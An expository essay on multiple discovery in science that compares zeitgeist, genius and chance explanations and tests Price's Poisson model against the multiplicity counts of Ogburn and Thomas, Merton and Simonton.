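# Chance models of multiple discovery and the Poisson fit to multiplicity counts

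## Multiple discoveries and the attempts to count them

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out the calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. Sociologists call such a case a *multiple*. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) applied the word both to near-simultaneous findings and to cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats someone else's finding from years earlier.

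Scholars have collected cases of multiple discovery for some two centuries because they seem to bear on whether a discovery would have come at about the same time whoever was working on it. Wallace also arrived at natural selection, so science would apparently have had the theory without Darwin. But the same fact is consistent with a chance process in which many people search for many things, most of them fail, and occasionally two find the same thing. A single case isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but the historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton thought that a large enough tally might be.

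Such a tally records the *grade* of each discovery, meaning the number of people or teams who made it independently. A doublet has grade 2, a triplet grade 3, and so on. Oxygen is a doublet, since Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered it. The laws of inheritance have grade 3 if the compiler counts only Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, who each rediscovered them in 1900, and grade 4 if the compiler also counts Gregor Mendel, who published them in 1865 to no effect. A discovery that only one person or team made is a *singleton*. Simonton added the word *nullton* for a possible discovery that nobody made. Nobody can identify a nullton, but much of the argument depends on how many there are.

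### Four lists

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917), in *The Superorganic*, listed a dozen or so cases in one long paragraph. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted the planet Neptune. Four Americans discovered anaesthetics in 1845 and 1846 and then disputed the credit for years. Kroeber also included the South Pole, which two expeditions reached in one summer, although its existence was already known. He gave no rule for choosing his cases and thought that anyone could fill a volume with more.

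Kroeber was arguing, without statistics, against the eugenicists and race theorists of his day, who explained the growth of civilization by heredity. He granted that individuals differ in inborn ability, but held that large groups average out alike, so what changes from one age to the next must be the stock of culture that people have to work with. Multiples were his best evidence, because if several people in one generation make the same invention and nobody in any earlier generation does, the difference lies in the generation rather than the inventor.

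Edward Sapir, a fellow anthropologist, replied in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* that Kroeber had shrewdly picked his examples from science and invention, where inevitability is easiest to defend, and that religion and art would have given him far more trouble. Sapir also doubted that a social force made discoveries inevitable. He argued that knowledge grows along fixed grooves largely because the world people investigate is itself fixed. That seems to explain why two chemists could both find oxygen, but not why both found it in the 1770s.

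*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas, contains the list that later writers cite most, with 148 entries. Ogburn and Thomas collected them from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, electricity, physiology, biology, psychology and practical mechanics, and followed the usual account where the histories disagreed. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's and William Harvey's contributions were so unequal. They kept other doubtful claimants but put question marks beside their names. The list is uneven. The entry for the telescope has nine names, most of them disputed, and the entry for the principle of hydrostatics pairs Simon Stevin, in 1608, with Archimedes.

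Ogburn and Thomas wanted to show that independent invention is common. A long list of convincing cases was enough for that, and they did not claim it was complete. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, similarly says the point of such lists is to show that several people are likely to have an idea at once when it lies close to existing knowledge. But a list made for this purpose is hard to use for statistics, because the ratio of doublets to triplets among the cases historians noticed may not match the ratio among all cases in history.

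Merton published a count of 264 multiples in 1961. He complained that the idea had not advanced in forty years, although people kept rediscovering it. He named Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among those who had noticed multiples and drawn the usual conclusion, and he was pleased that the hypothesis about multiples was itself a multiple. Merton thought that the evidence was easy to find in scientists' diaries, letters, notebooks, papers and biographies, and that social scientists had neglected it because priority disputes embarrassed everyone. Besides proving that multiples exist, he wanted to compare their frequency between sciences, study how scientists behave when a rival makes a discovery first, and work out how much duplicated effort a research system should fund.

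To test theories against each other, Simonton reanalysed the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas in a 1978 study. A year later he compiled a larger sample of 579 multiples, along with a sample of 789 scientists and inventors. Simonton describes four tests in *Select Publication Abstracts*. Two concerned the distribution of grades, over all the multiples and within single disciplines. The other two examined whether a scientist's eminence is associated with taking part in more multiples and with making the discovery first. Researchers have since moved from history books to databases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in the citations of more than 40 million journal articles.

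### Zeitgeist, genius and chance

The three theories that Simonton tested in 1979 were much older than his data. The *zeitgeist* ("spirit of the times") theory holds that shared knowledge, tools and needs make a discovery inevitable at about a certain time. Kroeber, who held the purest form of this view, wrote of Mendel's laws: "It was discovered in 1900 because it could have been discovered only then." He added that without the three rediscoverers, six people would have announced the same principles within another year. He was equally sure that if Wallace had died at sea and Darwin of an illness before publishing, others who were close behind would have completed the theory of natural selection. Leslie White, another anthropologist, rejected the idea that inventing the steamboat took talent. Someone had to put together a boat and an engine, he argued, and "An ape can do this" (quoted in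 Simonton's *Creativity in Science*, 2004).

Merton was more careful. He called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem, but he admitted that nobody knew how many were enough. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Merton warned that if a funding agency supported only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for a while. This is a large concession, because it makes inevitability depend on the number of investigators and their chances of success.

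Most discoveries seem to have one discoverer, which is an obvious objection to the zeitgeist reading. Merton replied in 1961 that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons, and that singletons are the leftover cases that need special explanation. The passage appears in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work. On this account, a typical singleton is a *forestalled multiple*. Others were on their way to the same result and would have reached it, but they stopped when they learned of the first announcement.

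Merton had two kinds of evidence for this. The first was that Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unknown to his contemporaries, and other people, with no announcement to stop them, later made the same discoveries. The second was how scientists behave. They hide early results, rush into print and quarrel over priority, and a sample of eminent American scientists ranked rivalry next after curiosity as a spur to their work. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. The behavior does establish that scientists expect to be beaten, but not that the feared rivals would have finished, since scientists may worry about competitors who were nowhere near. The Cavendish evidence is better, but it also has a gap, because historians will know about an unpublished discovery that nobody repeated only if they happen to find the papers.

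The *genius* reading attributes discovery to rare minds. Max Planck held that new ideas come from "an artistically creative imagination" and not from deduction, and the psychologist William James described the thinking of great minds as a seething cauldron in which the most unlikely ideas combine. If discovery takes a mind like that, there should be few substitutes for the discoverer, so multiples count against this reading. Merton tried to keep what was true in it by proposing that a genius is "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". On this view, without Newton, many lesser scientists would each have made some of his discoveries. The genius speeds up discoveries that are inevitable anyway.

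"Chance" has meant two different things in this debate. One is accident within a single laboratory. The physicist Ernst Mach wrote in 1896 about the part that accident plays in discovery, and the standard example has since become Alexander Fleming, who was not looking for penicillin when he found it. Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours only the prepared mind belongs to the same tradition. The other meaning, used in the *chance* reading of multiples, concerns many laboratories or people searching independently, each of whom may well fail. A multiple appears when more than one of them happens to succeed.

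Kroeber dismissed chance, finding it inconceivable that Darwin and Wallace had hit on the same idea by pure coincidence. But the chance reading doesn't require such a coincidence. On this reading, a shared scientific culture could have given them their common problem without guaranteeing that either would solve it.

### Why the grades might decide

The readings differ over how likely each researcher is to succeed, which affects how many discoverers a discovery has. If ten researchers work on each of a thousand possible discoveries without hearing about each other's work, and each has an even chance of success, about one of the discoveries is never made, so discovery is nearly inevitable. About 246 discoveries have five discoverers, the most common number, and only 44 have two. If each researcher's chance is instead one in ten, about 349 of the discoveries are never made, 387 have one discoverer,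 194 have two, 57 have three and 11 have four.

So if searchers work in isolation, inevitable discoveries should have high grades. A record with many doublets, far fewer triplets and even fewer quadruplets fits better with a world in which individual searches usually fail and many possible discoveries go unmade. Price proposed that this decline follows the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of successes in many independent trials when each has a small chance of success. If, as the genius reading holds, only one living person could make a given discovery, its grade cannot exceed 1, and multiples should be rare events in which two exceptional people happened to work on the same problem. This is presumably why Simonton also checked whether eminent scientists had more than their share of multiples. He concluded that his four tests supported chance most strongly, followed by zeitgeist.

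Merton's own idea of forestalling complicates this argument. Suppose that all ten researchers are certain to succeed within the year, but the first publishes in January and the other nine give up. The discovery is then recorded as a singleton. An inevitable discovery can therefore have a grade as low as 1, so a shortage of quintuplets need not count against the zeitgeist view.

The lists also leave out grades 0 and 1, the part of the distribution that matters most to the dispute, because a list of multiples starts at grade 2 by definition. The historical record contains singletons, but the compilers had no use for them. A catalogue of singletons would have proved nothing to a reader who took each of them for a forestalled multiple. It would also be hard to make, because the cataloguer would have to rule out an unknown second discoverer for every entry. Nulltons can't be catalogued because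 discoveries that nobody made leave no record.

Statisticians call counts with missing values of this kind *truncated*. In the one-in-ten example, a historian who listed every multiple would see only 264 of the thousand possible discoveries (by coincidence, the size of Merton's list) and would have to infer the other 736 from the relative numbers of doublets, triplets and all higher grades. The inference depends on the choice of model, because two models can give the same relative numbers but very different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody makes.

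## Price's model of random search

Price set out his model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), which began as lectures he gave at Brookhaven National Laboratory in June 1962 (Wray 2023, *A foundational text in scientometrics*). He pictured discoveries as ripe apples on a tree and researchers as a crowd of people who each pick at random. Some people get an apple to themselves, while an apple that two or more people grab is a multiple. Some apples are still on the tree when the picking stops.

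Price's image of ripe apples fits much of the zeitgeist reading. Shared knowledge and tools can put a discovery within reach of a whole generation, just as apples ripen whether or not anyone wants to pick them. But in Price's model, a ripe apple is picked only if someone's hand happens to land on it, so a discovery within reach may never be made.

The apples are not a worked-out theory of how scientists choose problems. Merton and the information scientist Eugene Garfield wrote the foreword to the 1986 reissue, which Garfield reprinted in *Little Science, Big Science... and Beyond*. In it they recall a colleague's remark that Price took data seriously, but not too seriously, and add that he liked to speak of "laws" where others would have said "hypotheses".

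### From apples to a formula

Suppose that n people search and that each has the same chance p of making one particular discovery. The chance that k named people succeed and the other n − k fail is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Any k of the n people will do, and there are n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose them, so the chance that the discovery has grade k is:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

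This is the binomial distribution, which also produced the earlier figures for ten researchers. It is awkward for historical work because it requires both n and p, and historians usually know neither.

The Poisson distribution needs only their product, μ = np, which is the mean number of discoverers per possible discovery, counting those with none. To derive it, replace p with μ/n and rearrange:

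P(k) = (μ^k / k!) × [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / n^k] × (1 − μ/n)^n × (1 − μ/n)^(−k)

Now let n grow while μ stays fixed, so that each person's chance shrinks as the crowd gets bigger. The fraction in square brackets has k factors on top, each of them close to n, so it approaches 1. The last factor also approaches 1. The factor (1 − μ/n)^n approaches e^(−μ), where e is about 2.718. That leaves the Poisson formula:

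P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The probabilities approach the Poisson values fairly quickly as the number of searchers grows. With μ = 1, the chance that nobody makes the discovery is 34.9% for ten searchers, 36.6% for a hundred and 36.8% for a thousand. The Poisson formula also gives 36.8%.

In a Poisson distribution, there are μ times as many singletons as nulltons, μ/2 times as many doublets as singletons, μ/3 times as many triplets as doublets, and μ/4 times as many quadruplets as triplets. A historian whose list leaves out singletons and nulltons can therefore multiply the ratio of triplets to doublets by three to get μ, then use μ to estimate the missing counts. This works only if the formula also holds for grades 0 and 1, which the historian can't test with a list of multiples. Bensman's *Urquhart's Law* applies the Poisson distribution and its relatives to library loans, where a librarian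 can count the books that nobody borrowed.

The formula depends only on the product np, so one can't infer the number of people searching from the counts. A μ of 1 could mean a thousand people with a chance of one in a thousand each, or a hundred people with a chance of one in a hundred each. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how many investigators it takes to make a discovery virtually inevitable, which Merton said nobody knew.

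The counts also can't show why p is low. In the apple picture, each person gets an apple, and p is the chance that it is a particular one. But p would be just as low if everybody worked on the same problem and nearly everybody failed. These very different accounts of scientific work lead to the same distribution of grades.

### A thousand apples

If a thousand people each pick one apple at random from a tree with a thousand apples, then μ = 1. The formula gives about 368 apples with no picker, 368 with one, 184 with two, 61 with three, 15 with four, and 4 with five or more.

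The apples with two or more pickers add up to 264, the size of Merton's list, as the multiples did in the earlier example with ten researchers. This match isn't evidence for the model, because the number of apples is a free choice. Two thousand people and two thousand apples would give 528 multiples in the same proportions, so only the proportions can test the model.

More than a third of the apples stay on the tree, even though there are as many pickers as apples, because so many people pick the same apple as someone else. Only 368 of the thousand pickers have an apple to themselves, and the other 632 share theirs. More generally, if somebody has made a discovery, the chance that at least one other person has made it too is 1 − e^(−μ). This is the same as the chance that anybody makes the discovery at all, since taking one person out of a large crowd hardly changes the odds.

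This weakens Merton's use of scientists' secrecy and haste to publish as evidence that discoveries are inevitable. With μ = 1, scientists would be right to worry about rivals, because 63% of discoverers have a rival who makes the same discovery. Yet 37% of the possible discoveries go unmade. Scientists can therefore have good reason to fear rivals even when discoveries are far from inevitable.

The model also makes coincidences look less remarkable than Kroeber thought. In *Methods for Studying Coincidences*, Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) use a general version of the birthday problem. In its basic form, the problem is to find how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. The answer is 23, fewer than most people guess. By the same calculation, if 38 pickers each choose from a tree with a thousand apples, there is a better than even chance that two of them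 choose the same apple. One particular pair, such as Darwin and Wallace, is very unlikely to meet on one particular apple, but historians search the whole tree and record every pair they find.

### How much searching makes a discovery nearly certain

The table gives the share of possible discoveries at each grade for four values of μ.

| μ | Nulltons | Singletons | Doublets | Triplets | Grade 4 or more | Triplets per 100 doublets |
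|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44.9% | 35.9% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 27 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 33 |
| 1.4 | 24.7% | 34.5% | 24.2% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 47 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 35.3% | 100 |

For a discovery to be 95% certain, the chance that nobody makes it, e^(−μ), has to fall to 0.05, which requires a μ of about 3. At that value, triplets are as common as doublets, and more than a third of all possible discoveries have four or more discoverers. For 99% certainty, μ has to be about 4.6, and quadruplets are then the most common grade.

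If Price's model is right and discoveries are nearly inevitable, historians should find at least as many triplets as doublets. A list with two or three times as many doublets as triplets would suggest a μ of between 1 and 1.5, which means that somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths of possible discoveries would go unmade. Simonton drew this kind of conclusion from the historical lists in 1978, writing that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", and that the advance of science is therefore largely indeterminate.

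The table also implies that random search becomes very wasteful as it gets closer to finding everything. On a tree with a thousand apples, the first thousand picks yield 632 different apples, the next thousand add 233, and the thousand after that add 86. Picking every apple at least once takes about 7,500 picks on average.

Merton asked how much duplication to fund. The answer depends on why p is low, which the counts can't show. If people duplicate each other's work only because they choose at random, a funding agency could assign each person a different apple and clear the tree with a thousand picks. If p is low because most people who attempt a problem fail, assigning one person to each problem would leave most problems unsolved. Merton had the second possibility in mind when he warned against funding only one team.

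### What the model assumes

The derivation assumes that the searchers succeed or fail independently. Students of the same teacher might violate this assumption by reaching for the same apples. In the extreme case, the thousand pickers form five hundred pairs, and both members of each pair always choose the same apple. The average is still one picker per apple, but about 607 apples stay on the tree, and no apple has exactly three pickers.

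The model also assumes that all searchers are equally likely to make a given discovery and that all discoveries are equally easy to make. If searchers are unequal but nobody's individual chance is large, the chance that everybody fails is still close to e^(−μ), where μ is now the sum of the individual chances. The approximation is less accurate when one searcher is exceptional. For example, if one person has an even chance of making a discovery and the small chances of everybody else add up to another half, μ is still 1, but the chance that nobody makes the discovery is 30% rather than 37%. Unequal discoveries are a more serious problem, because if some are easier to make than others, the counts no longer follow a single Poisson distribution.

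Price's assumption that every possible discovery receives the same amount of search is hard to reconcile with the growth of science, the main subject of his book. In their foreword, Merton and Garfield summarize his estimate of that growth as a factor of about 100,000 in three centuries. Merton's cases run from 1600 to 1950, according to Li and colleagues. For a discovery ripe in 1650 to have the same μ as one ripe in 1950, either the number of ripe apples must grow about as fast as the number of pickers, or each picker must become much less likely to find any given apple. Both are possible, but Price's model gives no reason to expect either.

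The amount of search also depends on when the counting stops. A nullton is a discovery that nobody has made by a certain date. If people keep searching for the same apples, μ keeps rising and the share of nulltons keeps falling. So we can't tell much from a μ of 1 for one period about whether somebody would have made the remaining discoveries a generation later.

Finally, the model assumes that no searcher hears of another's success, an assumption that Merton's forestalling breaks. The apple analogy is most misleading here, because a real apple is gone once somebody has picked it. In the model, an apple has to stay available to everyone until the search ends, even after someone has found it.

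### When searchers are few and likely to succeed

Even if all these assumptions hold, the Poisson formula is only an approximation to the binomial, and it requires a small p. Suppose that ten people search and that each has a 30% chance of success. Then μ is 3, as in the last row of the table above, but the exact distribution is different:

| Grade | Exact (ten searchers, p = 0.3) | Poisson (μ = 3) |
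|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 7 or more | 1.1% | 3.4% |

The Poisson distribution is more spread out than the exact distribution. It predicts too many discoveries with very few or very many discoverers, and it gives a probability of about 0.03% to eleven or more discoverers when only ten people are searching. The variance, which measures spread, is μ for the Poisson distribution, or 3 here, while the exact variance is np(1 − p), or 2.1. When individual success is unlikely, 1 − p is close to 1, so the approximation works well.

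The most important error in the Poisson formula is that it makes nulltons, or failures, almost twice as common as they really are. A historian who knew only the relative numbers of doublets and triplets would do a little better. Triplets are about 1.14 times as common as doublets in the exact distribution, so the historian would use the Poisson formula to infer a μ of 3.4 and a nullton share of 3.2%. This is close to the true 2.8% only because two mistakes partly cancel, since the inferred μ is too high and the formula overstates failure.

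The Poisson formula can be badly wrong when there are fewer searchers with better odds. Suppose two teams are working on a problem and each has a 90% chance of solving it. Both teams fail 1% of the time. The Poisson formula with the same mean, 1.8, gives a 17% chance that nobody solves the problem and a 27% chance of three or more discoverers, which is impossible with two teams.

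## How well the Poisson distribution fits the historical lists

The table gives the number of entries at each grade in the three lists that have figured most in the argument over Price's model.

| Grade | Ogburn and Thomas, 1922 | Merton, 1961 | Simonton, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 179 | 449 |
| 3 | 36 | 51 | 104 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
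| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 148 | 264 | 579 |

The totals match the published sizes of the lists, but that doesn't confirm the split between grades, so the individual cells and everything calculated from them are provisional. A check could start with pages 29 to 33 of *Creativity in Science*, where Simonton discusses the distribution of grades. At least one cell looks right, because the single Ogburn–Thomas entry of grade 9 is presumably the telescope, with its nine mostly disputed names.

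Li and colleagues attribute to Simonton a collection of 1,434 multiples dated between 1350 and 1990. It must be different from the collection in his 1979 paper, which couldn't have included discoveries from the 1980s.

Doublets outnumber triplets by 2.5 to 1 in the Ogburn–Thomas list, 3.5 to 1 in Merton's and 4.3 to 1 in Simonton's. In Price's model, discoveries that are 95% certain would produce about as many triplets as doublets. None of the lists is close to that ratio, so if the model is right, discoveries are far from certain. Testing the model requires comparing its predictions with the other multiplicity counts as well.

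Simonton took up that question in 1978, in *Independent Discovery in Science and Technology*. He compared the Poisson distribution with the first two lists and concluded that it could predict "almost all of the observed variation" in both. Besides the large share of failures, he inferred that historians may have greatly undercounted multiples, especially those with few discoverers. He also concluded that luck plays such a large part in discovery that the great-genius theory is no more tenable than social determinism. The fit is not enough to support this last conclusion, because a count of discoverers contains no information about how talented they were.

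### Estimating μ with two grades missing

The average grade in Merton's list, 2.58, overestimates μ. The list includes only discoveries with at least two discoverers, while μ is the average over all possible discoveries, including those with one discoverer or none. Using 2.58 as μ would underestimate the share of possible discoveries that go unmade, putting it below 8%.

The remedy is to work out what a Poisson distribution looks like to a person who can see only grades 2 and above. The chance that a discovery has grade 2 or more is 1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ). Dividing the Poisson formula by this chance, and cancelling e^(−μ), gives the share of listed multiples that should have grade k:

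P(k, given k ≥ 2) = (μ^k / k!) / (e^μ − 1 − μ)

The average grade in such a list is:

μ(e^μ − 1) / (e^μ − 1 − μ)

The standard method, maximum likelihood, is to use the μ that makes the observed list most probable. For this distribution, that is the μ at which the predicted average grade equals the average in the list. A μ of 1 gives an average grade of 2.39, a μ of 1.4 gives 2.58, and a μ of 3 gives 3.56. The best value for Merton's list is therefore about 1.4.

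The next table gives the results for all three lists. These estimates, and the later ratios and tests, are new calculations from the counts above and don't come from Simonton's papers.

| List | Average grade | Best μ | Standard error of μ | Implied singletons | Implied nulltons | Nullton share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogburn and Thomas | 2.72 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 95 | 58 | 19% |
| Merton | 2.58 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 224 | 160 | 25% |
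| Simonton | 2.29 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1,156 | 1,515 | 47% |

The lists lead to very different estimates of the share of possible discoveries that went unmade. The Ogburn–Thomas counts imply about a fifth, and Simonton's imply nearly half. The compilers were all sampling the history of science and technology, and famous cases such as the calculus are presumably on more than one list, but the gap between Simonton's μ and the other two is much too big for sampling error.

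The estimate of μ may depend partly on how thoroughly the compiler searched. Larger lists have a larger share of doublets: 61% for Ogburn and Thomas, 68% for Merton and 78% for Simonton. A historian who starts with the famous cases and keeps searching probably finds mostly obscure pairs, and each added pair lowers the estimate of μ. If so, an even longer list would give a lower estimate, and it isn't clear where the estimates would settle.

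### Explaining the variation and passing a test

With μ chosen for each list, the Poisson formula gives the number of entries to expect at each grade.

| Grade | Ogburn and Thomas: listed | Poisson | Merton: listed | Poisson | Simonton: listed | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 78.7 | 179 | 156.4 | 449 | 441.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 43.4 | 51 | 72.9 | 104 | 112.4 |
| 4 | 9 | 17.9 | 17 | 25.5 | 18 | 21.4 |
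| 5 | 7 | 5.9 | 6 | 7.1 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 2.1 | 11 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

One measure of fit is the share of variation explained. For Merton's list, the squared gaps between the counts and the Poisson predictions add up to only 4% of the squared gaps between the counts and their average (33 per grade), so the Poisson distribution explains 96% of the variation. It also explains 96% for Ogburn and Thomas's list, and 99.9% for Simonton's. On this measure, Simonton's 1978 verdict is right.

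But the measure is very easy to satisfy here. In Merton's list, about four-fifths of the variation comes from doublets being far more common than any other grade, and any curve that starts high and drops quickly will capture that. For example, a rule that makes each grade 37% as common as the grade below it explains 99% of the variation in Merton's counts, more than the Poisson distribution does. The rule was chosen only because it is simple and has the right average.

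A goodness-of-fit test estimates how often chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as these if the Poisson model were true. The usual version, the chi-square test, squares the gap at each grade, divides by the predicted count, and adds up the results. The division scales each gap to the prediction, so a surplus of nine is minor if the model predicts 156 entries but very large if it predicts two.

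The test is unreliable when predicted counts are very small, so it makes sense to merge all entries of grade 5 or more into one group. Merton's list then has a total of 19.3, with 3.3 from the doublets, 6.6 from the triplets, 2.8 from the quadruplets and 6.6 from the merged group. If the Poisson model were true, the total would exceed a threshold between 6.0 and 7.8 one time in twenty, and would reach 19.3 less than one time in a thousand. The threshold is given as a range because μ was estimated from the same counts before they were merged.

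The Ogburn–Thomas list scores 10.4, so it fails too, though less badly. Simonton's list scores 6.2, which is borderline. Most of that score comes from the eight entries of grade 5 or more, where the model predicts fewer than four. Merging those entries with the quadruplets lowers the score to 0.8, well below the threshold of 3.8, so the list passes.

Simonton's list fits the Poisson distribution much better than this comparison suggests, because it is more than twice as long as Merton's and the test is stricter for longer lists. If his list departed from the distribution in the same proportion as Merton's does, it would score about 42.

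The Poisson distribution explains nearly all the variation in Merton's list because it gets the general shape right. It is still decisively rejected as a fit, since it predicts about two discoveries with six or more discoverers and Merton has 11. Li and colleagues reexamined the list in 2025 and also found its tail too long for a Poisson distribution.

An exact fit is too strict a test of the model, since the real history of science surely departs from it somewhere, and a long enough list would reveal any departure. A fairer test is whether the departures affect the conclusions that people want to draw. They do here, because people usually fit the model to estimate the grades that are missing from the lists.

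### The ratio check

A simpler check needs no estimate of μ at all. It applies the rule for getting μ from doublets and triplets to every pair of neighboring grades. If the Poisson distribution holds and n(k) is the number of entries of grade k, then

(k + 1) × n(k + 1) / n(k)

should equal μ at every step, apart from sampling error. The missing grades don't interfere, since each ratio uses only two neighboring counts. Nor does the size of the list, as long as the compiler was equally likely to include a multiple of any grade.

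| Step | Ogburn and Thomas | Merton | Simonton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublets to triplets | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Triplets to quadruplets | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| Quadruplets to quintuplets | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| Quintuplets to sextuplets | 1.71 | 8.00 | 0 |

In Merton's list, the ratio rises from 0.85 to 8.00 when it should stay constant. The last figure is very uncertain because it compares eight sextuplets with six quintuplets, and the next ratio, from sextuplets to septuplets, falls back to 0.88. But the ratio also rises between the first two steps, which involve larger numbers. Simonton's first two ratios are nearly identical, as Price's model requires, and Simonton's list departs from the model only where it has few entries. The Ogburn–Thomas ratios vary too much to show a clear trend, although those after the first two steps are all above 1.65, the best-fitting μ for the whole list.

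Merton's ratios rise with the grade, so the model's failure on his list cannot be explained by real problems attracting ten people with good odds rather than thousands with poor ones. With so few searchers, the ratio should fall as the grade rises, because each success leaves fewer people who could still succeed. If ten searchers each have a 30% chance, it goes from 3.4 to 3.0 to 2.6. Assuming few searchers therefore widens the gap between the model and the list. Something else must be producing the extra high grades, such as differences in how easy discoveries are to make.

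The ratio check also shows how much the estimate of μ depends on which grades one uses. Merton's doublets and triplets alone give a μ of 0.85, which would leave 43% of possible discoveries unmade. The whole list gives 1.40, which would leave 25% unmade. If the model were right, the two estimates would agree within sampling error.

### Eleven entries

These results depend heavily on a few cases. The 253 entries on Merton's list with fewer than six discoverers pass the chi-square test easily, with a score of 2.8. Dropping the other 11 entries lowers the best-fitting μ from 1.40 to 1.03 and raises the nullton share from 25% to 36%.

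There is some reason to be suspicious of very high grades, though deleting the cases that disagree with a model is no way to test it. Each extra name on an entry requires another judgment about whether the claimant made the same discovery and worked independently, and compilers who wanted to show that independent discovery is common had little reason to be strict. Removing the disputed names for the telescope, for example, would move it a long way down the Ogburn–Thomas table.

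The length of the counting period also matters, because Merton's multiples include unwitting repeats of old discoveries. A result that stays obscure can be rediscovered this way for decades, but one that becomes famous at once can't. In Price's model, by contrast, picking ends at the same time for all the apples. A list that mixes obscure and famous results might well have too many high grades for a Poisson distribution, even if each search was as random as Price supposed.

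Historians can also make the opposite error, such as recording a triplet as a doublet because they overlooked the third discoverer. Nobody knows which kind of mistake is more common. I expect overlooked names to be common in entries about minor discoveries and wrongly credited names to be common in entries about famous inventions. These errors would stretch the distribution at both ends and make counts from a Poisson process appear to have a long tail.

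### Simonton's four tests

Simonton's 1979 paper, *Multiple Discovery and Invention*, compared zeitgeist, genius and chance as explanations in four tests, and the counts by grade were only half of its evidence.

The first test used the distribution of grades for all the multiples together, and on that test his list fits the Poisson distribution well. The second used the distribution within each discipline, which is useful because a pooled list can hide differences between fields. If chemists had a μ of 2 and mathematicians a μ of 0.5, the counts for each group could follow a Poisson distribution while the combined counts did not. A decent fit for the combined list also doesn't guarantee a decent fit for chemistry. But splitting the list leaves small numbers in each field. The whole list has only eight entries above grade 4, so the test within disciplines must rest almost entirely on doublets,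 triplets and a few quadruplets.

It's harder to say what each theory predicts for the two tests on eminence, which measure how many multiples eminent scientists take part in and how often they come first. If the zeitgeist theory is right, eminence shouldn't matter much, because the discovery was coming anyway. Under the genius theory, eminent scientists should come first. Few of their discoveries should also be multiples, unless one follows Merton, who took the many multiples of great scientists as evidence that a genius does the work of several lesser people.

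The chance interpretation is also consistent with a link between eminence and multiples. People who attempt more will succeed more often, and some of those successes will coincide with somebody else's. Two years earlier, Simonton had found that ten classical composers produced their best work roughly in proportion to how much they wrote. If scientists are similar, the most eminent are mainly the most prolific, and they would have more multiples because they make more attempts. So an association between eminence and multiples can't distinguish chance from Merton's version of genius.

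Priority is also a flawed test, though it looks like a better one, because scientists become eminent partly by being first. The winners of priority disputes would look more eminent afterwards even if chance had decided every dispute. Historians also search the papers of famous people more thoroughly, so they are more likely to find an early notebook that gives priority to Newton than one that gives it to someone forgotten.

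Together, the four tests favored chance over zeitgeist, but Simonton did not treat the result as decisive. He ends the paper by combining the main features of all three theories into a single account based on probability. This is milder than his 1978 conclusion that luck counted against both genius and social determinism. The milder position seems right to me because only the two tests on grades bear directly on Price's model, and both use a list that begins at grade 2.

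### Checking the missing singletons

The lists contain no singletons, but another sample provides a rough check on the number that the Poisson fit implies. For Simonton's 579 multiples, the fit implies 1,156 singletons, so about 1,735 discoveries should have been made by at least one person. But Simonton's 1975 study used a sample of 12,761 major scientific contributions made between 800 BC and 1900. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because the 1975 sample covers a very long period and may count a multiple once for each discoverer. Still, it is about seven times as large as the total that the fit implies.

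There are two ways to reconcile them. One is that Simonton's list contains only a small fraction of all multiples. With a μ of 0.76, a third of the discoveries that somebody makes have two or more discoverers. A third of 12,761 is about 4,250, so the list would include roughly one multiple in seven. This isn't outlandish, since Merton wrote in 1963 that the history of science records "thousands of instances" of independent discovery, and Simonton thought the lists were badly incomplete.

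An incomplete list does not distort the estimate of μ if the compiler missed the same fraction of multiples at every grade, but that is unlikely. Merton argued that scientists are more likely to notice and adopt a discovery announced several times, because a single announcement can be overlooked. If he was right, doublets should be the most under-recorded multiples, as Simonton also concluded.

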